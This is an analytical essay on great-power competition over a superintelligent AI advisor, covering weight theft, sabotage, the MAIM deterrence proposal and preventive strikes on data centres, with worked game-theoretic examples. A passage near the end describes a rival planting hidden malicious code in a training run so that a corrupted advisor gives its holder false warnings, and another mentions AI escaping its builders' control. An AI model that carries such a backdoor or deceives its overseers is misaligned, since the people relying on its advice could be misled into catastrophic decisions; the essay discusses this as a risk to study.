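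Some people might conclude that laboratories should leave great powers a chance to steal their model weights. Delaney describes a related argument without endorsing it. Someone who wants rivals to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, rather than let the United States race ahead, could recommend that laboratories not pursue SL5. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects, and their cyberattacks would be more effective, so they would have less need for missiles.

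SL4 security is an unreliable compromise between protecting a model and leaving a rival able to steal it. A laboratory at SL4 should keep out criminals and stop most standard state operations, while a great power's best effort might still succeed. But the laboratory can't use a security level to let in one state and keep out another that is equally capable. The rival also can't count on being able to steal the model, because the holder could improve its security at any time. If the rival learned that an upgrade was due next spring, it would have a reason to steal or attack before then.

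Weak security also creates risks that the two-state model leaves out. A thief can use the advisor without its builder's restrictions or monitoring, for example to design biological weapons. The thief may also turn the advisor into an agent while knowing less than its builder about how it behaves.

The weights may then spread to others. Suppose each owner of a copy has an independent 10% chance each year of losing it to someone else. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is about 65% with one owner and 88% with two. RAND cites one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A copy that criminals or terrorists obtain does not help restore parity between the two states.

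These dangers seem to outweigh the calm that theft might bring, especially since that calm depends on the rival's chips, its access to later versions and its confidence in its spies. But a worried rival may be relying on being able to steal the model, and strong security removes that option. A holder that tightens security could disclose test results and other signs of progress to replace the information the rival had been getting from its spies. The holder could also openly offer access to the advisor, if the rival had reason to believe the offer would last.

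## Sabotage and the threat of sabotage

A rival that can't steal the advisor can still damage the project building it, for example by corrupting a training run or cutting a data centre's power. It might do this to delay the holder, or might threaten to do it in the hope that the holder never starts the project.

Sabotage meant to cause delay works best when it stays secret and the holder's engineers blame the damage on their own bug. A threat of sabotage meant to deter, by contrast, works only if the holder hears it, believes it and knows what would trigger the sabotage. A rival that wants to prove it can break into the holder's computers may have to show how, and the holder can then fix the vulnerability.

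### What a year's delay is worth

In the worked example, the rival's yearly share falls from half the stake to a tenth when the advisor arrives. Suppose sabotage could delay the arrival by a year, and the two sides would split the stake equally during that year. The rival would then get 0.5 of the stake that year instead of 0.1, a gain of 0.4. If the sabotage has a 50% chance of working, the expected gain is 0.2.

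The rival counted a nuclear exchange as a loss of 100, so a 0.2% chance of one is an expected loss of 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, which cancels the gain from sabotage. Cancelling the gain from open war took a 2.1% risk, so sabotage makes sense only if it is much less likely than war to escalate. If war carries a 3% risk of a nuclear exchange and sabotage carries 0.1%, war is worth 4 − 3 = 1 to the rival, peace is worth 1.9, and sabotage is worth 1.9 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.0, which makes sabotage narrowly the best choice.

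A delay is worth more to a rival that can use the time. If the extra year lets it finish its own advisor and keep half the stake for all nine remaining years, successful sabotage gains it 9 × 0.4 = 3.6. With an even chance of success, the attempt is worth 1.8, so the rival could accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 1.8%. A close second therefore has the most to gain from a single act of sabotage. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. But a state in Russia's position would have to repeat the sabotage every year and risk escalation each time.

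### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

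The argument is that rivals have a reason to stop a state from building superintelligence whether or not that state can control it. A state that keeps control could undermine its rivals' security, and one that loses control could endanger everyone. The Center for AI Safety's summary, AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that the threat of intervention might be enough to deter such projects. TIME's opinion article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and China or Russia might do the same to American ones.

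Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that this is already roughly the situation. The case that states have the means to sabotage rival AI projects is fairly good. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

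There is much less evidence that states are acting on the motive. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who does not speak for the whole institute asked why no threats or sabotage against AI projects were yet visible, apart from export controls. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr likewise finds that neither the United States nor China seems to be thinking in these terms so far. Covert sabotage could have escaped notice, but a threat has to be heard to deter anyone.

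Under MAIM, states would respond to a dangerous project by climbing an escalation ladder. They would begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, move to physical attacks on AI facilities if the project continued, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The upper steps are open military attacks rather than sabotage. Starting with milder measures gives the other side a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether those measures are enough.

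Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make this process more predictable. States would discuss which activities they could not tolerate, tie their threats to specific security interests, and let each other check what their AI projects are doing. They would also avoid protecting those projects so heavily that a rival saw it as an escalation. Minimal versions of this regime need no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that such a regime would hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can build a verifiable deterrence regime.

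### Three premises and their odds

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China therefore takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
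| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

He defines disempowerment as the Chinese Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. Multiplying his three estimates gives about a 25% chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. His estimates also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China disrupts the American project and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are right, deterrence is about two-thirds as likely to fail as to succeed.

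### Whether China would expect to be disempowered

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China has little to fear if it stays close behind. They note that American AI was only about six months ahead, and that China could very probably steal a model if it wanted one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a short lead could grow quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. The first laboratory to reach this point might develop superintelligence before its rivals could catch up.

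Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different speeds in different fields, rather than in such a leap. There would then be no single moment when one state could impose its will on everyone else. Like Fearon, he expects many of the benefits to take years to arrive. His forecast is no more certain than the one he rejects, but it fits the case of a superintelligent advisor better.

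Even if a leap is coming, Chinese leaders may not see it. Delaney reports that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to its importance as American ones. Their argument about spying is convincing, but spying may not lead analysts to the right conclusions because, as Delaney says, it is much harder to predict what an unprecedented technology will do than to track its development.

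Hendrycks and Khoja also say that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, but they do not explain how it would overcome the practical obstacles that Fearon describes. An advisor seems less likely to overcome them than a system that acts. If that lowered the first estimate from 70% to 40% and the other two stayed the same, the overall chance would fall from 25% to about 14%.

### Whether China would carry out the sabotage

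A government that expects to be disempowered may still be afraid to sabotage a rival's AI because the rival could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney adds that AI facilities are closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack on them may look more aggressive than the attacker intended. This applies especially to an advisor that hospitals also consult.

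China would also have to decide when to act. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary responding to the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that each side would watch the other's AI development with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, an activity that would provoke sabotage. MIRI objects that this line comes very late. If the recursion went quickly, rivals might have too little time to notice it and respond. The approach would also be gradual, because each new model helps researchers a little more. A state could move forward in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, which strategists call salami slicing.

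Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how severe the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that there is no precise rule for when a NATO country would shoot down a Russian drone, but Russia would probably send more drones if it knew that nobody would shoot them down.

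These examples show that a red line need not be exact, but in both, everyone can see the event that might provoke a response. A blackout is obvious and a drone shows up on radar, but a recursion is software running in a building that ran other software the day before. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, and that its proposers underestimate how hard this is. MIRI notes that even developers can't reliably predict how well their next model will do a particular task, and that they can improve a model considerably after training. A foreign spy would have to judge the project from those developers' uncertain opinions.

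According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it can't detect the violation without the inspections the threat is supposed to secure. It could instead threaten targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but the other side would probably see that as blackmail.

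An advisor fits the proposed red line poorly. Hendrycks and Khoja define a recursion as fully autonomous research and distinguish it from research in which AI assists people. A holder whose engineers ask the advisor how to build its successor, and then do the work themselves, would not cross the line even if its lead grew every month. It is also unclear whether narrower abilities would count. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Kevin Frazier suggested to Hendrycks that superhuman skill in cyberattacks or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM. Hendrycks replied that "it would depend".

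### Whether the United States would back down

Rehman and colleagues object that a victim of sabotage loses only its AI programme, which is roughly what it would have given up by stopping voluntarily. The worked example supports this. A holder that builds the advisor gets 8.6 over ten years, and one that abstains gets 5. A one-year delay reduces the 8.6 only to 8.2, and even sabotage that stops the project permanently leaves the holder with 5, the same as if it had abstained.

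The holder loses whatever it spent on the project. If it spends 1, sabotage deters it only when the chance of stopping the project permanently is above about 72%. If that chance is 50%, the holder expects 5.8 from trying, which is 0.8 more than from not trying, so the rival would have to threaten a further punishment worth at least 0.8. That is nearly as bad as war, in which the holder loses 1 in the example.

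MIRI describes the same difficulty as a slide from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment. Denial persuades a state that its project will fail, while the threat of punishment persuades it that the project will do it more harm than good even if it succeeds. Strategists often consider credible denial more stable, but MIRI doubts that sabotage can stop a determined state from developing its AI.

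AI developers can recover quickly from sabotage. They track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference early, and they can go back to the last sound version. Destroying the hardware is also difficult. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware may vary in design and belong to several organisations, and an operator who spots an attack can turn off the power. Mazarr adds that neither great power could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

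The United States could also make its projects harder to reach by spreading training across many sites or moving it underground. Delaney counters that AI hardware is still very concentrated, and that protecting it would take time and money, which might let China catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja also emphasize the time and money required. They argue that a state that hardens its projects anyway, refuses to negotiate and ignores milder sabotage has confirmed that it intends to dominate, and that its rivals may then consider "sober next steps".

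They do not say what those steps are, but they acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Their inference about intentions is also doubtful, because a holder that expects sabotage has good reason to protect its data centres even if it only wants to sell medical advice.

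The best reason to expect the United States to back down is that it would have a lot to lose by refusing. Delaney thinks that the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that most American goals are compatible with China remaining a great power. He also expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably agree to limit its own, which would make a deal much easier to accept. If China kept racing while sabotaging American AI, the United States would be more likely to escalate. Domestic politics could also block a deal, because opponents would call it surrender. A president could avoid some of that criticism by presenting a slowdown as a response to America's own safety concerns.

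### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney list the conditions that make mutual assured destruction work and find that MAIM lacks most of them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons will probably survive to make retaliation devastating. Both sides know all of this.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence and say that critics make too much of the comparison. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is finished, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. They argue that it doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur either, because a state that expects its project to be ruined has less reason to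 start it.

This reply works for deterrence by denial, but less well for the escalation ladder, where each step is supposed to carry a warning. A rival can't easily use sabotage as a warning while keeping it deniable. If a training run fails and nobody claims responsibility, the holder may put it down to bad luck or blame the wrong country. Claiming responsibility would prevent that confusion, but it would also tell the holder whom to punish.

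Mazarr's more basic objection is that the Cold War superpowers avoided direct war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would turn first strikes into policy. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States protect its own by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. Hendrycks and Khoja advise nearly the opposite, since they want the projects to remain visible and vulnerable.

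In the worked example, each policy has a drawback. Hardening makes sabotage less attractive but leaves the rival's share at one tenth, so a rival that might have settled for sabotage could turn to war. Vulnerability gives the rival a milder option than war, but it also encourages sabotage whenever the rival overestimates the danger. Mazarr's approach looks better if AI advances gradually and a rival can hope to keep up. If one state is about to leap ahead, promising not to interfere would require the rival to accept exactly what it fears.

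MIRI prefers to keep the deterrence but draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can observe these more easily than a model's abilities. But an earlier red line would also delay many of AI's civilian benefits. The loss would be large for an advisor, because the computers that train it also serve ordinary users.

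Delaney separates the question of whether MAIM will happen from the question of whether it is desirable. The second depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without a delay, and how much worse a future under American dominance would be than one shared with China. People who agree on all the facts about deterrence could still disagree on these questions.

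### Games in which both sides sabotage

In the first of the games Root published through RAND in June 2026, the United States and China play a single-shot prisoner's dilemma in which defection means sabotage. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

Root then makes the game more realistic by adding "wonder weapons" that might follow from a breakthrough, letting the states play repeatedly, and allowing them to strike preemptively. Each change makes the situation less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, because in many games it helps players cooperate by letting them punish a betrayal in a later round. One possible explanation is that a breakthrough could end the game before a state can punish its rival.

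The shared risks that could make cooperation possible in Root's last model include misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that escapes its builders' control. We can illustrate how with the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma table rather than Root's. Suppose that each state that chooses sabotage adds a shared danger, which lowers both states' payoffs by L each.

If the other state cooperates, cooperation yields 3 and sabotage yields 4 − L. If the other state sabotages, cooperation yields −L and sabotage yields 1 − 2L. Cooperation is better in both cases once L is above 1. This result depends on each saboteur adding to the danger. If a second saboteur adds nothing, a state that expects sabotage still does better to sabotage too, however large L is. Shared danger then encourages cooperation only between states that already expect it of each other, as in the trust dilemma.

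Sabotage has an uncertain effect on the shared danger. It could reduce the danger by slowing a reckless project, or increase it if engineers hurried to make up for lost time or if no one noticed that safety controls had been damaged.

MIRI offers some informal evidence for Root's first result. In tabletop exercises where people play governments, the American and Chinese teams have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects usually continued, but more slowly. MIRI's essayist had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, but admits that the sample is small. The players also faced no real danger, which may have made them bolder than a real government would be.

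### What sabotage could reach in an advisor's case

An advisor is most vulnerable to sabotage during training, which needs many chips working together for a long time. The builder also has no finished model yet to back up elsewhere. Sabotage at this stage can delay the builder by months, even if engineers can restore an earlier version.

After training, backup copies of the weights protect the advisor, though sabotage could still limit how many questions it answers. But a government that mainly wants advice on its ten most important decisions needs far less computing power than a company with millions of customers, and it could keep a small reserve of chips.

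Answers the advisor has already given are even harder to sabotage. If it has explained how to make a missile harder to intercept, the explanation is in the engineers' notes and the missile may be in production. Suppose that, as a result, disabling a working advisor for a year restores only 0.2 of the 0.4 the rival has lost. With an even chance of success, the sabotage gains 0.1 on average, and a 0.1% risk of nuclear war cancels that gain. Sabotage is therefore worth much only if the rival acts early, when it knows least about what the advisor will be able to do.

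A subtler form of sabotage would undermine the holder's trust in the advisor. Delaney notes that China might insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have, and that the United States might then hesitate to use the model for sensitive purposes. The claim could be especially effective against an advisor, because advice is useful only to people who believe it. The holder could check some answers by experiment or against an older model's, but it could not easily check a prediction about what a foreign leader will do next week. A false claim of tampering would require almost no resources and damage no property. Real tampering would be much more dangerous, since a corrupted advisor might falsely tell its holder that the rival was about to attack.

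Theft could serve some of the same purposes as sabotage. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing a model's weights is a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two states. A state could also steal an advisor after its training ends, when sabotage can do little.

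## Preventive and preemptive attack

A rival that can neither steal the advisor nor quietly disrupt the project may consider an open attack. Before the advisor exists, the rival may attack to prevent a shift in power that would leave it weaker. Just after the advisor arrives, the side that has it may attack to stop anyone else from building one. Both attacks would be preventive. In a later crisis, either side might launch a preemptive attack only because it expects the other to strike within days.

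### Before the advisor exists

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Burdette and Demelash 2025), examines whether the race for AGI could tempt states into war. In its framework, the temptation depends on four variables: what kind of shift in the balance of power a state expects, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the other state looks inevitable. In passages that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, "conflict" includes excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as war. A state can therefore have a motive to attack even if it expects to be bullied but not invaded.

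According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change comes fast and the first mover keeps its lead. Clark adds that states may feel they have time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces. The benefits of an advisor's help with weapons would probably spread slowly, but the benefits of its help with AI research might spread faster.

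The attacker must also decide what to hit. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists data centres, chip factories, power plants, the models themselves, and people such as researchers and investors. Like sabotage, an attack could do the most harm before training ends. But Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively.

An attack that merely delays the advisor is worthwhile only if the delay is long. In the worked example, the rival gains 0.4 for each year without the advisor and loses 1 by going to war. A war that did not win the stake would therefore have to delay the advisor by more than two and a half years to be worthwhile, even with no risk of nuclear escalation.

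Leaders might look for a less risky attack that both sides could keep limited. Katzke and Futerman suggest that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because leaders would think them less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation. They also include tactical nuclear weapons among the options for a limited attack, which assumes that the victim would respond with great restraint. Mueller points out that attacks small or subtle enough to conceal may also have less effect. A raid large enough to stop a national AI project would be hard to pass off as a minor incident.

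If leaders think war is coming anyway, they have less to lose by starting it early. A dispute over Taiwan could create that belief. Rendall and colleagues note that the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there turns into war. The rival might then attack the advisor's data centres as part of a war it already expected to fight.

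Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This is a judgement about hypothetical cases, since no state has yet faced the choice of whether to attack.

If the first state with superintelligence gained a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could hold it to its earlier treaties. Because of this commitment problem, other states might prefer to fight before it gained that advantage.

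This argument explains why a state would fear the shift, but it does little to show whether an attack would succeed or how much the attacker would lose. Both considerations favour restraint when the target can make backups and has nuclear weapons. The argument also assumes a decisive advantage. Fearon doubts there would be one, and an advisor seems less likely to provide it than a system that acts. The RAND researchers' forecast is therefore more convincing for an advisor, though far from settled. Patell and Guest observe that writers on the subject differ dramatically about how likely preventive conflict is.

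### Just after the holder gets it

Most arguments about preventive attack concern a frightened rival, but Burdette and Demelash find that a state is relatively more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which may not lead to war.

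The worked example suggests one possible reason. Suppose the holder has just started using its advisor, nine years remain, and the rival will restore parity in a year by finishing its own advisor. As in the case of the stolen copy, war is worth 7.1 to the holder and peace is worth at most 5. The holder gains 2.1 by attacking, the same amount the rival stood to gain by attacking a year earlier.

The holder needs to be less sure than the rival did for attacking to be the better choice. If the rival's advisor makes no difference, the holder keeps nine-tenths of the stake, and peace is worth 1 + 8 × 0.9 = 8.2. Attacking is then better if the holder sees more than about a 34% chance that the rival's advisor will restore parity. Before any advisor existed, the rival needed to be about 42% sure that the holder's advisor would ruin it. The holder also has better evidence, because it has watched its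 own advisor work.

The holder may also have better means of attack. An advisor could find weak points in the rival's power grid or write code to disable its air defences. If this help halved the cost of war to 0.5, the holder's gain from attacking would rise to 2.6.

But a holder in this position already has most of what it wants, and might get the rest by threats. It could demand that the rival close its project, and a much weaker rival might agree, but the rival could then restart the work in secret. A nuclear-armed rival could also refuse, since even a 2.1% risk of a nuclear exchange would cancel the holder's original gain from war.

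The rival may still consider attacking after the advisor has arrived. If the holder needs three years to turn the advisor's answers into weapons, the rival's own forces can still compete during that time. But the rival would have to attack the factories that build the new weapons or the armed forces that will use them, because copies of the weights and designs may be anywhere and bombing the computers would no longer be enough. Such an attack would be much closer to general war.

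### When each side expects the other to strike

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed another route to war, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think that the burglar thinks so. Either might then shoot to avoid being shot.

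Two nuclear powers in a crisis face a similar problem, and how severe it is depends on what a first strike could achieve. Suppose that each side counts being struck as a loss of 100. A side that strikes first loses nothing if it destroys every enemy weapon, but loses 100 if even one survives. In the earlier illustration, a strike on 100 targets with a 99% chance of hitting each one left about a 63% chance that at least one weapon survived. The average loss from striking first would then be 63, so a government would do it only if it thought the other side was more than 63% likely to attack.

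If leaders believed that an advisor had raised the accuracy of their strike from 99% to 99.9% per target, they would expect only about a 10% chance that any weapon would survive. They would then have reason to strike even if they thought there was only a 10% chance that the rival was about to attack. Fearon doubts that anybody could estimate such odds reliably, but leaders who were overconfident in their estimate would have the same reason to strike.

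Fear of an attack can also make an attack more likely. Suppose each of two rival governments will strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above some threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 100%. Neither knows the other's threshold. If both see a 5% chance that the other will attack for reasons other than fear, neither strikes out of fear. If that chance is 15%, each must also consider that the other's threshold may be below 15%, which raises the chance of attack to about 20%. A government with a slightly higher threshold would then strike too, so the chance rises to about 24%, and the reasoning continues until both expect an attack. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a small increase in suspicion could turn a tense standoff into a war.

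Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI might worsen such a crisis. Secret cyberattacks could leave one side unaware that its systems were already compromised, so both might expect to win. Leaders would have to judge large amounts of AI-generated data under time pressure. A weaker state that was losing ground might automate its decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automation could discourage a disarming strike, but it would leave less time to correct a false alarm.

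Leaders in such a crisis would probably consult the advisor, and its advice could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI programmed to assume its opponents are rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that human officials avoided. A superintelligent advisor might not make those mistakes, but nobody could test it beforehand in a real nuclear crisis.

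Mueller argues that there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Reciprocal fear is consistent with this, because each government in Schelling's situation chooses to attack for a reason. Preventing such a war means removing that reason. A state whose submarines would survive a surprise attack can safely wait, and if its opponent knows this, the opponent can safely wait too.

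### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have considered or made preventive attacks on several nuclear programmes. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A State Department study that year had weighed the shift in power against the cost of a strike, as Burdette and Demelash do, and concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks.

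Israel made the opposite decision about Iraq, and in June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme, but the raid may not be the reason. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for weapons, and that the attack led Iraq to commit to a larger, secret programme.

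Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's uranium-enrichment sites in June 2025. In a leaked early assessment, American intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Afterwards, international inspectors could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026, Iran and the United States were in conflict again.

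In the worked example, each year of delay is worth 0.4 to the rival, so even a two-year delay would be worth only 0.8, less than the rival would lose by going to war. Israel and the United States presumably valued the delay more highly, because they feared a nuclear-armed Iran and expected to win the fighting. A rival could not expect to win against the United States or China, the states now closest to a superintelligent advisor, because both have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, unlike China in 1964, Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025.

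An AI project may also recover faster than a nuclear one. A country that loses its enriched uranium has to produce more, but a holder with backups can load its weights onto other computers. Even if an attack destroyed every copy, research elsewhere would continue. If better methods kept halving the necessary computing power every eight months, a holder that rebuilt its project after two years would need only an eighth of the original computing power to reach the same level.

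Nuclear programmes are also easier to judge from outside than AI projects, because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. The data centres that run an advisor may also host hospital records and online shops, so an attack would harm many people with no connection to the project.

The analogy does seem to hold in part. Bombs can destroy equipment but not what people have learned, and an attack may persuade the victim to work harder and in secret. A holder that had meant its advisor mainly for civil use might respond to a raid by handing the project to its army.

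### Striking data centres as policy

In August 2026, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, brought the idea of preventive attack into the policy debate. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, examines how AGI might affect American competition with China. It recommends a scenario exercise in which American officials would work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. It also says that if China made a surprise breakthrough, Washington should consider extreme actions, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes could come before the system was finished, and officials would have to choose targets and weapons and weigh the risks.

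Stokes proposed that governments study an attack as an option, but did not call for one now. He had in mind a state that is usually ahead and suddenly finds itself behind. If the United States had no AGI of its own, it would be attacking to prevent a monopoly, which is the less likely of the two cases Burdette and Demelash compare.

Other parts of the report weaken the case for striking. CNAS holds that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state that had it would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might not always work. The longer this took, the more time the United States would have to catch up after a Chinese breakthrough. The report also recommends planning to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Theft would be much less likely than bombing to start a nuclear war.

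The report divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. It warns that these phases could blur together if AGI's emergence is neither distinct nor observable. A planner who wanted to strike while China was on the cusp might then be unable to tell when that was. CNAS wants Washington to track the inputs to AGI and the thresholds that leading systems cross, but this would only partly solve the problem.

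Publishing such options also has the drawback of alerting the rival. A Chinese official who reads that American experts are discussing strikes on data centres has a new reason to harden those buildings, hide the work or prepare to retaliate. An American official would draw similar conclusions from a Chinese report. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up further talks. An exercise on intervention would probably be easier to explain if those talks were already working.

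In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Mueller had anticipated such cases in 2025, when he wrote that in a war over something else, such as Taiwan, a state might hit the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Such wartime attacks differ from a preventive attack on an AI project. The Iranian attacks show that a state at war will bomb commercial data centres, including those of an American company in a third country. They provide little evidence about whether bombing could stop a superintelligent advisor, which might depend on many sites in the homeland of a nuclear power.

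### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

A holder can try to avert an attack in three ways, according to Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. It can protect its project so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish the attacker, or make peace more attractive to the rival.

Protection includes shooting down missiles, hiding facilities, hardening them against damage and keeping spares. Because these defences are already in place, their effect does not depend on what the rival believes the holder will do. But the holder pays most of the cost in advance, and the rival can choose the weakest point. Steel doors at a data centre achieve little if the rival can bribe an engineer or cut the only power line. Defences also deter less if attacking is cheap, because a state that can attempt a cyberattack for almost nothing may try it even if it expects to fail.

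Mueller's options for protecting the advisor include destroying the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. This would itself be a preventive or preemptive attack. Between the United States and China, it could lead to a major war, so trying to protect the advisor might provoke the attack that the policy was meant to prevent.

Threats may cost less than defences, since the United States already maintains forces meant to deter China. The holder would probably have to threaten more than an equal blow against the rival's AI industry, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its mediocre data centres for the chance to destroy the holder's excellent ones. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons may do much to discourage large attacks, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. But a nuclear threat is not believable if the attack it is meant to deter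 would do too little damage, and neither side can be certain how much damage is enough.

A government can make smaller threats more credible by committing to them in public, so that backing down would be embarrassing. It can also announce exactly what would trigger retaliation, though a careful opponent may then do everything just short of it. Placing likely targets near civilians would make escalation seem more probable, but it would put those civilians in danger. All these threats depend on knowing whom to punish. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a saboteur or hacker might hope to stay hidden.

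A state can reassure its rival so that the rival is less afraid of peace. Mueller's examples include technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms, openness about a project's aims, and even deliberately leaving AI facilities vulnerable. A group of countries developing AI together might reassure Beijing even without including China, if America's allies seemed likely to restrain American ambitions. For an advisor, this could mean requiring several governments to approve its military use. Such promises can fail. Mueller thinks benefits work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, and when neither side has much reason to break the agreement.

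These policies can undermine one another. A holder cannot fully protect its data centres if it also leaves them vulnerable to reassure the rival. Sharing technology may reduce the rival's hostility but improve its ability to attack. Missiles that make retaliation believable can also be used to attack first, so building more of them may frighten the rival. An open attack on the rival's military AI would probably convince the rival that the holder was preparing for war.

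Some measures avoid most of these conflicts. Spare data centres and backup power make an attack less useful without threatening anyone, and better tracing of cyberattacks helps to deter covert ones. In a passage quoted by Clark, Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. However, private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist paying for spare capacity if they do not see the need for it.

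Frelinger and Mueller's 2026 "Rideout" strategy centres on resilience and the ability to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. It is inspired by developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. It aims to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, whoever wins the AI race.

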